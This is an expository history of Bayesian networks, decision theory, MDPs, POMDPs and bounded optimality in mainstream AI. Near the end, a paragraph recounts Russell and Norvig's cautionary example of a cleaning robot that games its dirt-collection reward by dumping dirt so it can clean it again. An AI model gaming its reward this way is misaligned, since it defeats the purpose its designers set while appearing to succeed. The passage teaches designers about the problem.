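In the alarm network there is never more than one route between two nodes. Researchers call such a network a polytree, and Pearl's belief propagation gives exact answers on it. Each message is a short list of numbers that summarises the evidence on one side of a link. After both neighbours have called, the calculation for Burglary goes as follows:

1. The message from John's node to Alarm is (0.90, 0.05), the probability of his call with and without an alarm. The message from Mary's node is (0.70, 0.01).
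2. At Alarm, the algorithm multiplies the two messages together, which gives (0.63, 0.0005).
3. It combines this with Alarm's table and the probability of an earthquake to get the message to Burglary, (0.592, 0.00149).
4. At Burglary, it multiplies the message by the prior, (0.001, 0.999), and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1. The probability of a burglary is 0.284, as before.

A similar message from Alarm to Earthquake puts the probability of an earthquake at about 18%. Messages also travel downwards. If only John has called, the message from his node combines at Alarm with those from the two causes, and the resulting message to Mary's node gives a 4% probability that she will call. A message to a node always leaves out whatever came from that node. Otherwise, Mary's call would come back to her node as if it were new evidence.

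Two sweeps update every node, one from the edges of the network to a chosen node and one back out. The time grows only in proportion to the size of the tables, so a polytree with ten thousand nodes is manageable if each node has few parents.

### Loops

The method fails when two nodes are connected by more than one route. In another of Russell and Norvig's examples, half of all days are cloudy. Compared with a clear sky, a cloudy one raises the probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowers the probability that the lawn sprinkler is on from 0.5 to 0.1. Both rain and the sprinkler wet the grass.

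Overall, the sprinkler is on 30% of the time and it rains 50% of the time. Belief propagation passes these probabilities to the grass node along separate paths and treats them as independent, so it calculates the probability of both happening on the same day as 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The right answer is 0.09, because the two tend to happen on different days. Evidence can also travel round a loop back to where it started, and the algorithm then counts it twice, as in the Chernobyl example.

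One remedy is to merge nodes until no loops are left. If Sprinkler and Rain become a single node with four values (both, only the sprinkler, only rain, neither), the network becomes a chain from Cloudy to the merged node to the grass, and message passing is exact again. A junction tree does this systematically. The program links any two parents that share a child, ignores the direction of the arrows, and adds links until every loop of four or more nodes has a link across it. Each group of nodes that are all linked to each other becomes a cluster. The clusters form a tree, and passing messages between neighbouring clusters gives them the same probabilities for the variables they share.

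The statisticians Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published a method of this kind in 1988, and commercial software came to rely on it. Its weakness is the size of the clusters. A cluster of thirty yes-or-no quantities has over a billion possible combinations of values, so a densely connected network again requires a huge table.

Another of Pearl's methods avoids large tables by solving the network once with the sky assumed cloudy and once with it assumed clear, then averaging the results. The probability that rain and the sprinkler occur together is 0.08 on a cloudy day and 0.10 on a clear day, which average to the correct 0.09. The method saves memory, but it may take far longer because the number of cases doubles with each yes-or-no node that has to be fixed this way.

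### How hard is inference?

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast solution method, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Such a method would also yield fast methods for a very large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

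*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that the proof works because a Bayesian network can contain a logic puzzle. For a formula with n yes-or-no variables, the network has a node for each variable, true with probability one half, and more nodes that check the formula piece by piece. The last node is true exactly when the whole formula is, so its probability is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ. A program that could always calculate this probability quickly could therefore quickly tell whether any formula has a solution and count its solutions.

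Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximating the answer is NP-hard too. *Reasoning with Uncertainty*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the result for any guaranteed error below 0.5. A program that always answers "one half" is never wrong by more than 0.5. If NP-hard problems have no fast solution, as is commonly believed, then no fast method can guarantee a smaller error on every network.

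The reason is that even rough answers are enough to solve the puzzle. Suppose the evidence is that the formula is true, and we want to estimate the probability that its first variable is true. The estimate must be above one half if the variable is true in every solution, and below one half if it is false in every solution. Otherwise, either value is part of some solution. We can therefore set the variable to true if the estimate is above one half and false otherwise, then do the same for each remaining variable in turn, and we will reach a solution if there is one. Methods that use random numbers almost certainly can't avoid this difficulty either.

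These results apply to the worst case. Fast methods still exist for polytrees and for any network whose junction tree has small clusters. Even with loops, exact inference takes time proportional to at most the cube of the number of nodes if every quantity follows a bell curve and depends on its parents through a weighted sum.

*An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) traces the hardness of approximation to probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. According to Huggins, the paper's algorithm is fast if, for each value of a node, the ratio between its highest and lowest probability across all the states of the node's parents is not too large. In the alarm network the largest ratio is 950, since the alarm rings with a probability of 0.95 in one case and 0.001 in another. The condition excludes logic puzzles, which need nodes that follow their parents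 with certainty.

The condition is not always met in practice, because much of what experts know is close to certain. But the difficulty of some networks is no reason to prefer logic to probability, since finding out whether a logical formula has a solution can also be hard. That difficulty does count against the most literal design for a Bayesian AGI, a program that answers any question about any network exactly and quickly. The Bayesian standard still defines the correct answer, even when computing it would take too long.

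### Approximate answers

Engineers responded by giving up guarantees and using approximations that work well on many networks. The simplest method is to simulate the network many times, from causes to effects, and keep only the runs that match the evidence. When Russell and Norvig simulate 100 days in the sprinkler example, the sprinkler is on in 27 of them and it rains in 8 of those. The estimated probability of rain when the sprinkler is on is therefore 0.296, close to the exact answer of 0.3. In the alarm network, however, both neighbours call in only about two runs out of a thousand, so the program would discard nearly every run.

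Likelihood weighting avoids the waste by fixing the evidence in advance and weighting each run by how probable the evidence is in that run. Every run has two calls, with a weight of 0.63 if the alarm rang and 0.0005 if it didn't. But the alarm still rings in only about 2.5 runs per thousand, and those few dominate the estimate. Dagum and Chavez (1993) note in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that probabilities close to zero are a problem for simulation methods more generally.

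Markov chain Monte Carlo produces each sample by changing the previous one. It starts from any state that fits the evidence, then repeatedly draws a new value for one unobserved node, using the node's probabilities given the current values in its Markov blanket. Under mild conditions, the share of time it spends in each state approaches that state's posterior probability. The time this takes depends on the network and can be very long when some changes of state are extremely improbable.

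Variational methods replace the network with a simpler one, adjusted to be as close as possible to the original. The most drastic version treats all the unobserved quantities as independent of each other. This makes the calculation much easier, and for some networks it also gives firm upper and lower limits on the answer. But the simpler network may leave out connections that matter, such as the one between burglary and earthquake after the neighbours have called.

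People can also run belief propagation on a network with loops, though it may give wrong answers or never settle on one. For years researchers paid this approach little attention. In 1998 Robert McEliece and his colleagues noticed that turbo decoding, a highly successful way of correcting errors in transmitted data, was exactly this calculation. It was fast and accurate there, even though the networks were very large and full of loops.

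### Learning a network from data

The tables can come from data as well as from experts. If the homeowner has a complete record of past days, she can fill them in by counting. If there were 100 days with an earthquake and no burglary, and the alarm rang on 29 of them, she enters 0.29. A Bayesian treats this number as uncertain. A simple way to do this is to add two imaginary cases, one with an alarm and one without, which makes the estimate 30 out of 102. The imaginary cases affect the estimate mainly when there is little data. They can also represent an expert's opinion, which real cases then gradually correct.

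Counting alone doesn't work when some quantities went unrecorded. If the homeowner knows who called but not whether the alarm rang, a program can start with guessed tables and use them to fill the gaps. With the tables above, a day with two calls has a 76% chance of having had an alarm, so it counts as 0.76 of an alarm day and 0.24 of a day without one. The program re-estimates the tables from these fractional counts and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. This method, called expectation-maximisation, never makes the fit to the data worse, but it may stop at tables that fit better than any similar ones without being the best overall.

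Learning the arrows is harder. Five nodes allow 29,281 different networks, and ten allow more than four quintillion, so a program usually starts with one network and tries adding, removing or reversing one arrow at a time, keeping the changes that improve a score. The score rewards a good fit to the data and penalises extra arrows, because adding arrows nearly always improves the fit. Data alone may not show which way an arrow points. "Rain influences wet grass" and "wet grass influences rain" can fit a table of observations equally well, so a person has to add what she knows about causes.

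### Pathfinder and QMR-DT

Pathfinder was one of the first large tests of whether Bayesian networks were practical. It helped pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases from what they saw under the microscope. According to *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992), it covered more than 60 diseases and 130 features, with some probabilities as small as one in a million. Its developers took the probabilities from an expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani, because measuring them all by experiment would have taken too much time and money.

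*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared two versions of the program. The simpler one used the assumptions of Idiot's Bayes, and the other used a Bayesian network to represent the connections between features. The network contained 74,854 probabilities, but the program could calculate most of them from others, so Nathwani had to supply only 13,736. Building the network took about 85 hours, compared with 48 for the simpler version. These results were a strong answer to critics who had said a realistic probabilistic system would need an impossible amount of information.

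To test Pathfinder, a pathologist who was not a specialist entered the features she saw in 53 cases. The best diagnosis agreed with the gold standard in 47 cases for the simple version and 50 for the network. The gold standard was Nathwani's judgement from the same list of features, not the patient's true disease, so the test measured how well Pathfinder reproduced the opinions of the expert who had supplied its probabilities. Heckerman and Nathwani concluded that Pathfinder was at least as accurate as Nathwani, but 53 cases are too few to establish that. The test also could not have shown Pathfinder to be more accurate than Nathwani, because any disagreement with him counted as an error.

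They chose this standard because, in a separate study that used the true diagnosis instead, the non-specialist's mistakes in recognising features had hidden any difference between the two versions. The network improved the reasoning, but much of the error came from the observations a person entered.

In twelve cases in the comparison, Nathwani rated the network's answer much higher than the simple version's, and the connections between features contributed to eight of these improvements. The pathologist had entered connected features in only three of the eight. In the other five, the improvement came from more accurate probabilities, which the graph had helped Nathwani to estimate. For instance, he could judge the colour of certain cells more accurately when he considered each type of cell separately than when he had to average over all the types in his head.

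Pathfinder avoided most of the difficulty of inference because two lymph-node diseases rarely occur in the same place. A single node could represent the diagnosis, with one value for each disease. This doesn't work in general medicine, where a patient can have several diseases at once. Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a program for internal medicine, covered more than 600 diseases and about 4,000 findings, and ranked the diseases with an improvised scoring scheme. Researchers later recast QMR as a Bayesian network, QMR-DT, with a layer of diseases, a layer of findings, and arrows from each disease to the findings it can cause.

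A finding with twenty possible causes would normally need a table of more than a million numbers. QMR-DT avoids such tables with a shortcut called noisy-OR, which assumes that each disease has its own independent chance of failing to produce the finding. If a cold fails to cause a fever with probability 0.6, flu with 0.2, and malaria with 0.1, then a patient with all three has no fever with probability 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. Three numbers thus replace a table of eight. Russell and Norvig report that CPCS, another network for internal medicine, needed 8,254 numbers for its 448 nodes, while full tables would have needed nearly 134 million.

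Inference remained difficult, because 600 diseases that may each be present or absent allow about 10¹⁸⁰ combinations. A fever also links all the diseases that might have caused it, since evidence for flu accounts for the fever and makes malaria less likely. Each further symptom links another group. In 1991, Michael Shwe and Gregory Cooper applied likelihood weighting, an approximate method, to large-scale medical diagnosis, so such a system did not need a fast exact method.

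### Older models as special cases

Several models that engineers and scientists had developed separately turned out to be Bayesian networks. For example, Idiot's Bayes is a network in which a disease is the only parent of every symptom.

A hidden Markov model describes something that changes over time and can't be observed directly. In speech recognition, the hidden state is the sound a speaker is making, and the observation is a measurement of the sound that reaches the microphone. As a Bayesian network, the model is a chain of hidden states, with arrows from each state to the next and to its own observation. This network has no loops, so belief propagation gives exact probabilities. Speech researchers already had an algorithm that makes a forward and a backward pass over a recording, and those passes are the two sweeps of message passing in belief propagation.

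The Kalman filter, which engineers had used since the 1960s to track aircraft and spacecraft, has the same graph. Its quantities are continuous and its uncertainties follow bell curves, so a mean and a variance are enough to describe each one. Suppose the filter predicts that an aircraft is 100 metres from a marker, with a variance of 4, and a radar reading with a variance of 2 puts it at 106. The filter applies Bayes' rule, with the prediction as the prior. The reading gets twice the weight of the prediction because its variance is half as large, so the new estimate is 104. The new variance is 4 × 2 ÷ (4 + 2), or about 1.3, which is lower than that of either source.

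Researchers could now see that diagnosis, speech recognition, aircraft tracking and the decoding of error-correcting codes, which had seemed to be different subjects, used the same calculation on different graphs. A better algorithm for one could therefore help with the others, and it was reasonable to hope that more of intelligence would fit the same scheme. However, a network with enough arrows can represent any joint distribution, so drawing a model as a Bayesian network shows only that the model is probabilistic. The useful discovery was that so many successful models had graphs simple enough to compute with.

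### Variables chosen by people

In most of these systems, people chose the nodes, and that choice could matter more than the probabilities. Necrotizing lymphadenitis, one of the diseases in Pathfinder, has two subtypes. In one, a pathologist always sees dead tissue and sometimes sees many plasma cells. In the other, dead tissue may be absent, but there are never many plasma cells. A sample with many plasma cells and no dead tissue therefore rules out both. The first version of Pathfinder had a single entry for the disease and kept it as a possibility, because each observation, taken separately, was compatible with it. Heckerman and Nathwani corrected this in the second version by adding the subtypes, a distinction that exact inference in the first version could not have revealed.

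Learning from data removed only part of this dependence on people. The usual methods could estimate the probability tables and search for arrows between quantities, but they started from a list of quantities that someone had chosen to record. Even when a program estimated a hidden quantity, a person had often decided to include it and where to put it in the network.

An ordinary Bayesian network also has a fixed set of variables. This suits a lymph node or an alarm better than a street scene, where nobody knows in advance how many people and cars there will be. Russell and Norvig described extensions that could reason about objects and relations, including whether two names refer to the same person. They expected these extensions to be useful for vision and language, but in 2003 they considered the research at an early stage. A system with general intelligence would have to find most of its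 own variables in what it sees and hears, but belief propagation can begin only after someone has supplied the variables.

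## How did mainstream AI turn beliefs into decisions?

A Bayesian network can estimate that a patient has a 40% chance of heart disease. Whether a surgeon should operate also depends on how good or bad the possible results would be (their utilities), and on whether another test is worth doing first. Decision analysts had worked on such questions since the 1960s for businesses, governments and hospitals. They asked experts for the probabilities and the decision maker for the utilities, then recommended the option with the highest expected utility. By 1991, according to Henrion and colleagues, there were about as many professional decision analysts as professional builders of expert systems.

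*Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Breese and Henrion, 1988) surveyed what AI could gain from these methods. A medical expert system has to diagnose the illness, decide which tests to order and recommend a treatment. Bayes' rule is enough for the diagnosis, but choosing tests and treatments also requires utilities, which rule-based systems either left implicit in their rules or ignored. The researchers wanted to help people make decisions, much as a calculator helps people who are poor at mental arithmetic. Decision analysts had found that clients learned less from the final number than from seeing why one option was better.

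### Influence diagrams and the value of information

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with added nodes for decisions and utility. An arrow into a decision node shows what the decision maker will know when making that decision. An arrow into the utility node shows what the decision maker cares about.

Henrion and colleagues give the example of a patient who may need heart bypass surgery. The patient must decide whether to have an angiogram (an image of the arteries) and whether to have the operation. In the diagram, arrows run to the surgery decision from the patient's chest pain and from the test result, but not from the disease, because nobody will know for certain whether the patient has it. The utility depends on how long the patient lives, how good that life is, and what the treatment costs. The patient decides how much weight each of these gets, so two people with the same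 test results may rightly get different advice.

A much simplified version shows how the calculation works. Suppose the chance of disease is 40%, and the patient rates the four possible results in years of healthy life:

| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 8 | 9 |
| No surgery | 5 | 10 |

Surgery has an expected utility of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 9 = 8.6, and no surgery has an expected utility of 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.0, so the patient should have the operation. With a perfect test, she would have surgery only if she had the disease, and her expected utility would be 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 10 = 9.2. The gain of 0.6 years over 8.6 is the value of perfect information, and it is the most she should give up for any test.

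A real test is worth less because it can be wrong. If the angiogram is right 90% of the time, whether or not she has the disease, she should have surgery only after a positive result. Her expected utility is then 9.02, so the test is worth 0.42 years. In this theory, information has value only if it might change what someone does, so the same test would be worth nothing if the chance of disease were 90% to begin with. Even after a negative result, she would still have a 50% chance of disease and should still have the operation.

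The same calculation partly answers the old complaint that nobody knows the probabilities. With these utilities, surgery is better whenever the chance of disease is above 25%. A doctor who can't decide between 35% and 45% doesn't need to, because surgery is better at both. Decision analysts call checking whether a different estimate would change the decision sensitivity analysis, and they used it to find the few numbers they needed to estimate more carefully.

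Someone still had to draw the diagram, and decision analysts usually drew a new one for each client. The program RACHEL, which advised couples with fertility problems, used rules to build a diagram for each case, but its rules covered only fertility. Henrion and colleagues noted that a program for all of internal medicine would need vast knowledge, because almost any fact might matter to some patient.

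### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Microsoft tried to put these ideas into software for millions of people. Eric Horvitz, Jack Breese and David Heckerman had moved there from research on medical expert systems, and in 1993 they began a project called Lumière to work out what users of a program were trying to do and when they would like help. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how the team first tested whether human experts could do this. Volunteers worked on tasks in Excel while experts in another room watched a copy of the screen and typed advice. The volunteers thought the advice came from an experimental help system.

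The experts could often work out what a user wanted, but they were usually unsure, and bad advice did harm. Users took bad advice seriously and tried the features it mentioned. The experts took this to mean they had guessed right and gave more of the same advice. With practice they learned to speak up less often and to say "if you are trying to do this, then...".

The Excel prototype had a Bayesian network that covered about 40 problems a user might have. Its evidence included searching through several menus, undoing an action, and pausing after a burst of activity. A pause raises the probability that the user wants help, but something else in the room may also have distracted the user. The network included both causes. Older actions counted for less than recent ones. If the user typed a question, the prototype combined the evidence from the words with the evidence from the actions.

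The prototype also calculated the probability that the user would welcome help at that moment, and offered it only if this probability was above a threshold. The reason for a threshold comes from expected utility. If a welcome offer raises the user's utility by 1 and an unwelcome one lowers it by 3, offering help is worthwhile only when the probability that it is welcome exceeds 75%. Users could move the threshold with a "volume control" in the help window. If they ignored the window, it showed a brief apology and disappeared.

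Microsoft shipped a descendant of Lumière in January 1997 as the Office Assistant, an animated character in Office 97. It could recognise far more goals than the prototype, up to thousands in each application, but its models were shallower. It kept no lasting record of the user's skill, used only a few recent actions, and ignored those actions when the user typed a question. The designers also left out the calculation of when to offer help, and the Bayesian part worked only when the user asked for help.

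The Assistant interrupted people because the Office team had added a fairly simple set of rules that brought the character forward with tips, as Horvitz explains in *Lumiere Project*. His group worried that this would distract users and hoped that later versions would use the Bayesian method instead. Annoyance at the interruptions is poor evidence against decision theory, because the product made them without using it. But Lumière is also poor evidence that decision theory worked in practice, because the released product used probabilities to interpret what users wanted and left out expected utility.

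### Markov decision processes

An influence diagram suits a patient with two decisions to make, but a robot may make thousands, each of which affects the next. Researchers who wanted to plan such sequences by expected utility borrowed a model from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run things efficiently. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of:

- a set of states that the world can be in;
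- a set of actions;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), the immediate reward expected from action a in state s.

The next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent always knows which state it is in, but not what its actions will lead to. It tries to maximise the expected total of its rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. One can also read γ as the probability that the process continues for another step.

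A solution to an MDP is a policy, which gives an action for every state. Traditional AI planners produced a fixed list of actions instead, and the list became useless if one of the actions had an unexpected result. The best policy follows from the Bellman equation, which defines the value V(s) of a state as the most that the agent can expect to gain from there on:

V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ × sum over s′ of T(s, a, s′) × V(s′)]

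In other words, the value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state. V appears on both sides of the equation, but a program can solve it by value iteration, which starts with one step left and works backwards.

Suppose a factory machine earns 10 a day when good and 4 a day when worn, and a good machine has a 20% chance of wearing out each day. Repairing a worn machine takes a day, costs 5 and makes it good again. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. With one day left, the owner should run a worn machine. With two days left, running it is worth 7.6 and repairing it only 4. With three days left, running it is worth 10.8 and repairing it 11.1, so repair becomes the better choice. As the number of days grows, the value of a good machine approaches 77.1 and that of a worn one 64.4, and repairing a worn machine remains the best choice. If γ were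 0.5, the owner should never repair the machine, because the later gains would count for too little.

For a fixed discount factor, the time this takes grows only as a fixed power of the number of states. But the number of states doubles with each extra yes-or-no fact, as does the size of a full probability table.

### Planning over beliefs

A robot in an office building may not know which corridor it is in, because many corridors look alike. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) represents this uncertainty. After each action, the agent receives an observation o rather than the state itself. The model includes an observation function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o if action a has led to state s′.

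Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, split such an agent into two parts. One part keeps a belief b, which is a probability for every state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × [sum over s of T(s, a, s′) × b(s)] ÷ P(o | a, b)

The sum predicts the new state from the old belief, and the observation then corrects the prediction. The Kalman filter does the same calculation but represents beliefs as bell curves, which would not suit a robot that is almost sure it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh.

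The other part of the agent chooses an action from the belief. Nothing else in the agent's history could improve the choice, so the belief can replace the state in an ordinary MDP. The reward for an action becomes its average over the states the agent thinks possible. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that this looks odd, because the agent seems to earn rewards merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the agent's expected reward is the true one because it updates its beliefs from a correct model of the world. This assumes that the agent has such a model, and they left open how it would acquire one.

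A POMDP needs no special rule about when to gather information, because the value of every action already includes the value of any information it provides. For example, an agent looks at a sign if the resulting change in its belief is worth more than the delay.

### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrated this with an agent facing two closed doors. One hides a tiger and the other a reward, and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The agent gains 10 points for opening the safe door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

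Opening a door blindly is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45, so the agent should listen first. Suppose it hears a growl on the left. The probability that the tiger is on the left is now 0.85, and opening the right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. That is still worse than paying 1 to listen again. If the second growl also comes from the left, Bayes' rule gives:

0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.97

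Opening the right-hand door is now worth about +6.7. If the second growl had come from the right instead, the two growls would have cancelled out and the agent's belief would be back at one half.

If the agent can play indefinitely, the best policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then open the opposite door. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the required difference rises to five. The agent's caution comes entirely from the numbers in the problem, with no separate instruction to be careful.

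An agent can follow this policy without calculating any probabilities, just by keeping count of how many more growls it has heard on one side than the other. Kaelbling and colleagues drew the policy as a small graph in which each node gives an action and each observation leads to another node. The designer's program did the Bayesian calculation in advance. The agent therefore meets the Bayesian standard exactly, but it doesn't fit the blueprint of a machine that updates probabilities as it acts. Some POMDPs, however, have no optimal policy that fits in a finite graph.

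### How hard is planning?

A plan for a POMDP must include a response to every possible observation, so the number of possible plans grows very fast as the plan gets longer. The tiger problem has three actions and two observations, which gives 3 plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four.

Most of these plans are never worth using. A plan's expected value is the average of its values in each state, weighted by the agent's belief. With two states, each plan's expected value is therefore a straight line across the range of beliefs, and the best achievable value is the upper edge of all the lines. A program can discard any plan whose line never reaches that edge. In the tiger problem, only 5 of the 27 two-step plans remain.

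Discarding plans doesn't remove the difficulty in general. Finding the best plan for a POMDP over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe such problems are even harder than deciding whether a logical formula has a solution, the problem used to prove that exact inference is hard.

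*Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) reported that the existing methods from operations research were highly inefficient. The three researchers developed a faster method, but in 1998 it was still impractical for problems with more than about 15 states and 15 observations. With approximate methods, they found a very good solution to a robot navigation problem with 16 observations and 89 states, fewer than the 128 possible combinations of seven yes-or-no facts.

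The POMDP was nevertheless a very complete description of a rational agent. It covered uncertainty about the present, uncertainty about the effects of actions, the value of gathering information, and goals that could take a lifetime to achieve. *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving*, a later paper by Joelle Pineau and colleagues, calls it "possibly the most general representation" for planning by a single agent under uncertainty. It gave a precise account of what mainstream AI meant by an ideal agent, but researchers also made clear in the same literature that nobody could build that agent for a problem of realistic size.

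### Deciding how long to think

Some researchers responded by applying decision theory to reasoning itself. The British statistician I. J. Good had distinguished two kinds of rationality, as Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman recount in *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (1989). Type I rationality follows the axioms of decision theory regardless of the time and effort the reasoning takes, while Type II takes that time and effort into account. In 1968 Good applied the idea to game-playing programs.

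In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Horvitz set out a programme for AI that makes decisions with limited time and computing power. He pointed out that the axioms of probability and utility don't specify which quantities to include in a model, how much detail to use, or what to do when time runs out. A doctor in an emergency may do worse by waiting for an exact answer than by acting on a rough one. Horvitz therefore made the utility depend on the computation as well, so that a delay, or an answer the doctor can't understand, lowers it. On this view, a Bayesian should sometimes prefer a crude rule of thumb to a full Bayesian analysis, and can justify the choice by expected utility.

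For this to work, a method must have a useful answer ready whenever it is interrupted. Horvitz favoured methods whose answers improve steadily over time. Suppose that three successive seconds of calculation would raise the value of a decision by 5, 2 and 0.5, and that each second of delay lowers it by 1. The program should calculate for two seconds and then act.

Researchers call this metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. It resembles deciding whether to listen for the tiger, except that a calculation brings no new evidence. An ideal Bayesian reasoner, with unlimited computing power, would already know the result of the calculation, so it would not need metareasoning.

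Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied metareasoning to the board game Othello. Most game programs looked ahead through possible moves and replies using alpha-beta, a method that skips moves that cannot affect the result. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald built a program that estimated how much each further step of the search was likely to improve its choice of move, and took the most valuable step first. It soundly beat an alpha-beta program that used the same formula to judge positions, and it examined significantly fewer of them.

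To keep the estimates quick to compute, their program valued each step as if it would be the last one before the move. Russell and Wefald showed that this assumption fails in general. A version of the tiger problem in which the agent can walk away without penalty shows why. After one growl, opening a door is worth −6.5, so the agent would walk away, as it would have without listening, and a single growl is worth nothing. An agent that valued one growl at a time would therefore never listen, even though a plan to listen twice and open a door only if the growls agree is worth about 5 before subtracting 2 for listening.

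Metareasoning also takes time. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (1990), Horvitz and Breese studied how to divide a fixed amount of time between planning a computation and carrying it out. If a program also has to reason about that division, it needs another level of reasoning, and the sequence has no natural end.

### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), tried to end the regress by changing what the theory asks for. They described four kinds of rationality:

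- A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. No such agent exists outside trivial environments, because choosing an action takes time.
- A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
- An agent with metalevel rationality chooses the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision. Finding that combination is often harder than the original problem.
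- A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program that its machine can run.

The last definition can be written as a formula. Let M be a machine, E the environment it will face, and V(l, M, E) the expected utility of running program l on M in E. The bounded-optimal program is then:

l* = the program l, among all those that M can run, for which V(l, M, E) is highest

A given machine can run only finitely many programs, so a best one always exists. The best program may choose poorly in some situations, as long as no other program would do better overall. There is no regress, because the designer looks for the program before the agent has to act. V already includes the time the program spends on any metareasoning.

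Russell and Subramanian constructed bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines and illustrated them with an automated mail-sorting facility. Finding the best program for more complicated machines is usually too hard, so they also defined a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has this property if, on harder problems, it does as well as the best program would do on a machine slower by some constant factor. They thought few people would dispute that bounded optimality was desirable, but admitted that their proposal to define AI as the study of it "may, or may not, stand the test of time". Their definition gives designers a clear goal but little help in reaching it, since they still have to know the environment and the utility function and search an enormous set of programs.

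Limits on computation can also change which behaviour is best. If two players with unlimited reasoning ability play the Prisoner's Dilemma for a fixed number of rounds, they will betray each other every time. They have nothing to lose by betrayal in the last round, so they expect it, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that players with limited memory can reach an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate, which a forecast based on the ideal agent would fail to predict.

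Bounded optimality keeps expected utility as the standard and leaves the design of the agent open. Russell and Subramanian deliberately did not assume that an agent reasons, or even thinks, to leave room for researchers such as Rodney Brooks, who built robots that reacted directly to their surroundings without planning. They also suspected but could not prove that simple designs that eventually calculate the right action were a bad starting point for finding programs that do well in the time available. So by 1995, prominent defenders of the rational agent in mainstream AI had said in print that the best real agent might contain no explicit probabilities or utilities.

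## How dominant was the probabilistic approach?

Pearl, Horvitz, Russell and their colleagues had worked out how a machine could hold beliefs as probabilities and act on them. Whether other AI researchers agreed with them is harder to say, since researchers can praise a theory and still build their programs another way. The evidence comes from the textbooks students learned from and the work researchers presented at conferences and published in journals.

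### The rational agent in the textbook

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* appeared in 1995 and quickly became the standard undergraduate text. By 2003 more than 600 universities and colleges had adopted it. Subramanian (1994), in *A review of Russell and Norvig's new AI text*, called it the first attempt to present AI's technical achievements to a broad scientific audience through agents acting in real environments. She was not a neutral judge, since she was Russell's co-author on bounded optimality, but textbooks of the 1980s had indeed not organised the subject around agents.

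Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, the book's second chapter, define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. What is rational for an agent depends on four things:

- the performance measure, which defines success;
- everything the agent has perceived so far;
- what it knows about its environment;
- the actions it can perform.

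An ideal rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected score on the performance measure, given what it has perceived and any knowledge its designer built in. In the 2010 version of *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig dropped the word "ideal" but otherwise barely changed the definition.

Under this definition, a rational action is the best choice, which may not have the best result. In their example, a man crosses an empty street in Paris to greet a friend, and a cargo door falls off an airliner and crushes him. He acted rationally because he could not have foreseen the door. Someone who crosses a busy road without looking acts irrationally even if he has seen no truck, because looking first would have raised his expected score.

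A designer may choose a bad performance measure. In a 1995 footnote, Russell and Norvig warned that if people reward a cleaning robot for the amount of dirt it collects, a clever one will bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean it up. By 2010 they had moved the example into the main text, where the robot dumps the dirt back on the floor and cleans it up again. They advised designers to reward the result they want, such as a clean floor, rather than the behaviour they think will produce it. The standard textbook was therefore teaching undergraduates, through the example of a vacuum cleaner, that a rational agent can follow its instructions in a way that defeats their purpose.

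Russell and Norvig then describe four designs for an agent, using an automated taxi:

- A simple reflex agent reacts to what it perceives at the moment. If the car in front is braking, it brakes.
- An agent that keeps track of the world also uses memory. On some older cars, one picture isn't enough to tell whether the brake lights have come on, so the taxi compares it with the previous picture.
- A goal-based agent works out what its actions will lead to. At a junction, it takes the turn that leads to the passenger's destination.
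- A utility-based agent compares outcomes by how good they are. Many routes reach the destination, but some are faster, safer or cheaper, and the agent can weigh these advantages against each other and against the chance that something will go wrong.

Each design is more flexible than the one before. If it starts to rain, a goal-based taxi can revise its estimate of how well its brakes work and adjust all its driving accordingly, whereas the designer of a reflex taxi would have to rewrite many rules.

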